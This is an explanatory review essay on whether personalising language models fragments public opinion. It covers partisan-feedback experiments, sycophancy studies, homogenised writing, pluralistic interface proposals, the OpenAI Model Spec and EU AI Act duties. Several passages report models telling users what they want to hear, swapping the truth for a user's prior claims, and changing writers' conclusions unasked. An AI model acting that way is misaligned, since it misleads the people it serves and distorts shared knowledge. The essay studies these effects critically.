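Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, listed the benefits and risks of personalised models before such products were common. The benefits include more useful answers, better service for people whose dialects or disabilities current models neglect, and a say for more people in the values a model expresses. The risks to individuals include having their existing beliefs confirmed and being profiled, where a system assumes a person's values from their demographic group. Kirk and colleagues also warned that society could become polarised as people meet fewer opposing views and have less information in common.

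They repeated these warnings in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The main question it leaves open is which bounds are appropriate and who decides. In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a summary for general readers, Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024) added that the risks were no longer purely theoretical, because people could now personalise ChatGPT. Gârbacea argues that language models could create stronger filter bubbles than recommender systems, because they analyse and summarise information as well as selecting it.

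The warning will come true only if customised models give conflicting answers on public matters, in line with what their users already think. Those answers must then affect people's beliefs, and the effects must add up across a population.

In 2023, the evidence for most of this came from other technologies. Kirk and colleagues cited research on echo chambers in social media, bias in search engines and feedback loops in recommender systems, and acknowledged that much of their argument was informed speculation. Their direct evidence from language models was about sycophancy. The comparison with social media is imperfect because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the answer itself, in private, where nobody else can object to it. However, a user can ask a chatbot for the opposing case and get it in seconds. Some of the narrowing on social media also comes from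 people's own choices about what to read, and those choices would persist whatever happened to the models.

### Do models drift apart when different groups train them?

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They took 500 survey questions on which US Democrats and Republicans differ, had a model write eight answers to each, and simulated users who preferred the answer with the most support in their party. They then trained one copy of the model on the preferences of an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on the preferences of an audience with those proportions reversed.

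The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. For each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries.

Two copies can also diverge by chance, and the main experiment had no pairs with identical audiences to measure this. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B gives a rough estimate. Disagreement was 31.9% when each copy learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8% when all of it did. Chance therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap, although each condition was run only once.

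Divergence also depends on how hard the developer trains the models. Under gentler preference training, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral. More feedback increased disagreement in the smaller experiment, from 20.6% to 32.9% when the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 50, even though the questions and the mix of users stayed the same.

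The differences could spread to subjects the feedback never covered. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole subject from training, such as economic or foreign policy, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions about it, depending on the prompt format. The other models were less consistent, and Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare.

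This is good evidence that feedback from different groups can make models behave differently, but the percentages don't estimate what happens in real products. The researchers chose lopsided audiences and divisive questions to make the effect visible. The answers were also multiple-choice, and survey training can leave a model's free writing unchanged, as it did with Jo's small model.

### One set of weights can fragment too

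Serving everyone the same weights doesn't prevent fragmentation. Törnberg and colleagues also trained single models on both parties' preferences, labelling each example with the user's party. Naming a different party in the prompt then changed Mistral's answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen's to only 3% to 4%. Mistral had diverged least when each audience trained its own copy, so a model that is less prone to one kind of fragmentation may be prone to the other. This experiment had one run per model.

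Models can do this without any such training. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models shift their stance on policy questions even when users disclose only their identity, which means the model must infer their opinion from a stereotype. When users disclosed both identity and opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the shifts from each alone.

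Models may also shift more for some groups than for others. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) summarises a study in which models leaned towards the opposition party by default. They moved strongly towards the ruling party for conservative users but only slightly further towards the opposition for progressive users. The paper also covers studies that found answers varied with a user's race, gender and age, even on tasks with objectively correct answers.

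Personalisation can also change a model's factual answers. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that models with access to a user's history often gave answers that matched the user's earlier statements instead of the truth. Kelley and Riedl, by contrast, saw no consistent effect on factual questions when they described a user in the prompt. This may be because a history contains specific claims that a model can repeat, while a description of someone's age and personality does not.

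These findings come from models personalised through prompts, profiles and memory, which are far more common in consumer products than personal adapters. A limit only on weight changes would not cover most of the fragmentation people are likely to encounter today.

### Would the differences keep growing?

Törnberg and colleagues describe a possible spiral in which people choose models that suit their politics, the models learn from those people, and the growing differences make the next choice more partisan. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

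The researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models to see where this might lead. At each step, users picked a model partly by political fit, and each model moved towards the average feedback of its own users. The update also pulled each model back towards a common baseline. Small initial differences could grow into lasting ones, and the models mostly kept their original left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, the differences largely stopped growing, so the growth depended on each model learning from its own audience.

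Whether the spiral starts depends on how strongly users respond to political fit, which the experiment with people can't determine. The simulation links the two through this formula:

g = tanh(αd)

Here g is the gap between the two parties in how often they choose a given model, d reflects how far apart the models seem politically, and α is the strength of users' response. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as αd grows. The observed gap of 19.9 percentage points fits either a moderate response to a visible difference (α of about 2 and d of 0.10) or a strong response to a faint one (α of about 4 and d of 0.05). Plausible values lie on both sides of the point where differences begin to grow. No one has tested whether people would notice the differences that the partisan training produced and choose models accordingly.

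### Do people's beliefs follow?

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, some debated a standard chatbot, and some debated a chatbot that had information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' stances shifted considerably towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information made both shifts larger. Exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's stance.

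This counts against the idea that a personalised chatbot quickly changes people's opinions. It is weaker evidence against entrenchment, because a person whose views are hardening would also show little change on a scale of agreement. The chatbot's movement is a warning sign, since a chatbot that starts out disagreeing with someone may end up agreeing with them. The participants had only one conversation, so the experiment can't show what years of use would do.

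*When Personalization Misleads* measured the effect on learning, using a language model to simulate the learners. Those who studied facts with a personalised model ended up with less accurate knowledge than those who used an ordinary one. However, simulated learners may be more trusting than people.

Nobody appears to have measured how models with customised weights affect the opinions or knowledge of a real population. Törnberg and colleagues changed the weights but used a simulated population. Jiang and colleagues studied real people, but varied only the information about them that the chatbot was given. The claim that customisation polarises society is therefore plausible, but only parts of it are supported by evidence.

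### Can anyone audit so many versions?

Kirk and colleagues point out that personalised models are hard to regulate because they keep changing and every user has a different one. An auditor who approves one version learns little about the others. Gârbacea replies that developers can personalise models within bounds while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety for everyone, and that shared models already behave inconsistently. This answers the objection that personalisation must abandon common standards, but someone still has to check that each version meets them.

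An operator can find common differences fairly easily by asking a random sample of versions the same factual questions and comparing the answers, although a sample can miss rare faults, as with refusal tests. This is harder for outsiders, who can't sample adapters that a company keeps private or that never leave people's phones. Törnberg and colleagues add that companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so models could gradually diverge without users or even the operator noticing.

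### The case against a single model

Using one model for everyone also has drawbacks, because somebody's preferences still shape it. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early project, five contractors supplied half of the feedback, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer evidence, including a study in which the answers of 19 models from several developers reflected their makers' ideologies. In another study, models simulating the positions of 277 professional philosophers produced agreement on questions that divide the real philosophers.

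Critics of using a single model for everyone often cite a rise of nearly 70% in neutral essays, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all. The rest had it generate at least 40% of their text, and neutral essays were 68.9% more common among them than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would become 34%.

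Gârbacea attributes the change to prolonged exposure, but the participants wrote only one essay each. The experiment shows how heavy use affects a piece of writing, but it didn't test whether long use changes a person's opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the chatbot at random but let participants decide how much to use it. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them, which may explain part of the increase. The heavy users said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the other participants.

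A second experiment by the same team is stronger evidence of homogenisation, because it compared different revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions were small and varied. The models made larger changes in a similar direction, and sometimes altered a writer's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar. Their versions tended to favour self-driving cars, which shows that homogenised writing isn't always neutral.

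These results are a good reason to worry about a shared default, but Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test whether customised models would do better. Customisation can also homogenise people. Kirk and colleagues describe users becoming more like their past selves, more like similar users, or more like the technology's defaults. If every member of the retailers' association gets the same arguments against the ban, the members' views may converge while the association and the cycling club move further apart. Giving each group its own model could therefore cause homogenisation and fragmentation at the same time.

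### Alternatives to separate models

Under Overton pluralism, retailers and cyclists would get the same arguments for and against the car ban. But the model may stop presenting both sides as soon as the user expresses an opinion.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, focus on what happens after a user expresses an opinion. If a model agrees with retailers that the ban is bad and with cyclists that it is good, its answers reflect the city's range of opinion, but nobody encounters a view they didn't already hold. They argue that a model should instead acknowledge the limits of any view it gives, point out where reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a reason. It would tell a cyclist who insisted that the ban was obviously right what it could cost shopkeepers. If the cyclist produced new evidence on trade, the model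 could revise its answer and explain why, but it shouldn't do so just because the cyclist repeated the claim more angrily.

In a small test on contested questions (198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), both models shifted towards users' views and gave poor reasons for doing so. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that any such test needs a standard for what counts as a good reason, and that this standard is open to dispute.

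Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several labelled voices side by side, which for the car ban might be a shopkeeper, a cyclist, a disabled resident and a fact-checker. Community models like those in Modular Pluralism could supply the voices. The labels make it obvious that each answer is partial, and the user has to weigh the answers instead of accepting a single reply. But several voices can also pressure people to conform. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated participants. If three of the four voices opposed the ban, users could be persuaded simply because most of the voices agreed. Few researchers have tested such interfaces with real users.

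A model that raises disagreements fits most easily into ordinary conversation, because it adds a sentence or two where they matter. Separate voices show most clearly who holds each view, and suit decisions that deserve more reading. Neither helps a retailer who has already decided and wants a persuasive letter in the association's style. A reasonable compromise is to customise how a model writes while giving everyone the same range of views on contested public questions. But style and views are hard to separate in training data. Graham and colleagues found that training a model on answers about country music changed its politics.

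Developers could also keep separate models but pool the feedback that trains them, which nearly eliminated the divergence in Törnberg and colleagues' small experiment. For this to work across the market, competing companies would have to cooperate, but they have commercial reasons to keep their data to themselves and please their own users. Someone would also have to decide whose feedback counts and how to protect minorities in the pool. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that engineering can't settle such questions, because a system can serve some people well at others' expense. On this view, institutions need a continuing process for the people affected to contest how a model behaves.

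### Rules about what may vary

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one.

The first tier consists of fixed restrictions on output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. The model's provider must enforce them. The second tier consists of optional rules, set by the provider or by a business that builds a product on the model. These can forbid or require something, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis. In the third tier, users choose whatever they like within the limits set by the first two. A cyclist could ask for blunt, two-sentence answers about the car ban, but couldn't switch off a second-tier rule that requires both sides to appear.

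The scheme makes clear who decides what, but it leaves the hardest choices open. False claims about trade are usually legal, so the first tier wouldn't cover them, and companies would choose whether to require factual accuracy. Kirk and colleagues say they haven't fully specified the principles for assigning rules to tiers. They also recognise that the scheme relies on companies acting in good faith or facing regulation. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open-weight model without those companies' rules, and even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that enforce the first tier.

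OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a similar structure. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers steer their products within them, and users direct the model within what remains, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi compared this version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the strictest prohibitions unchanged. The spec also has lower-ranking principles that users can override explicitly, and weak defaults that can give way without an explicit request.

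The new version removes most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences. It is stricter about opinions. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not infer one only from what it thinks the user wants to hear. The model may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours when comparing job offers, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them.

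These rules are much easier to apply to prompts than to personal adapters. An adapter learns from a person's history without an explicit request, and its training doesn't separate a taste for short sentences from a political outlook. The user also can't see from the adapter which assumptions it has absorbed. To make adapters follow the rules, a developer would have to test each one for opinions its owner never asked for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its current models don't fully meet the aim the document describes.

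### Who is legally answerable for a fine-tuned model?

If the retailers' association fine-tunes another company's model, it isn't obvious who is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible once somebody else modifies one. Under European Commission guidelines, another law firm, CMS, explains in *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

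When the original model's training compute is unknown, modifiers can use a fixed threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for general-purpose models, and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Training an adapter for a seven-billion-weight model takes roughly 28 billion operations per token, so three passes through a history of 200,000 tokens would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is about one two-millionth of the lower threshold, and a million such adapters together would use about half of it.

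A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy for it, but doesn't take on these duties for the original model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, by contrast, the original provider never creates a new model by fine-tuning its own, however much computation it uses. A company that trained an adapter for each of its million users would still be the provider of one model, with one set of duties. This keeps responsibility with one company, but it treats a million versions that may differ as the same product.

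Small organisations avoid a heavy burden under the guidelines, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, as Graham and colleagues showed with small datasets. A political slant also doesn't obviously change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the retailers' association could give its members a strongly partisan model without becoming a provider. Data protection and other laws would still apply, but the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models would do little to limit this kind of fragmentation.
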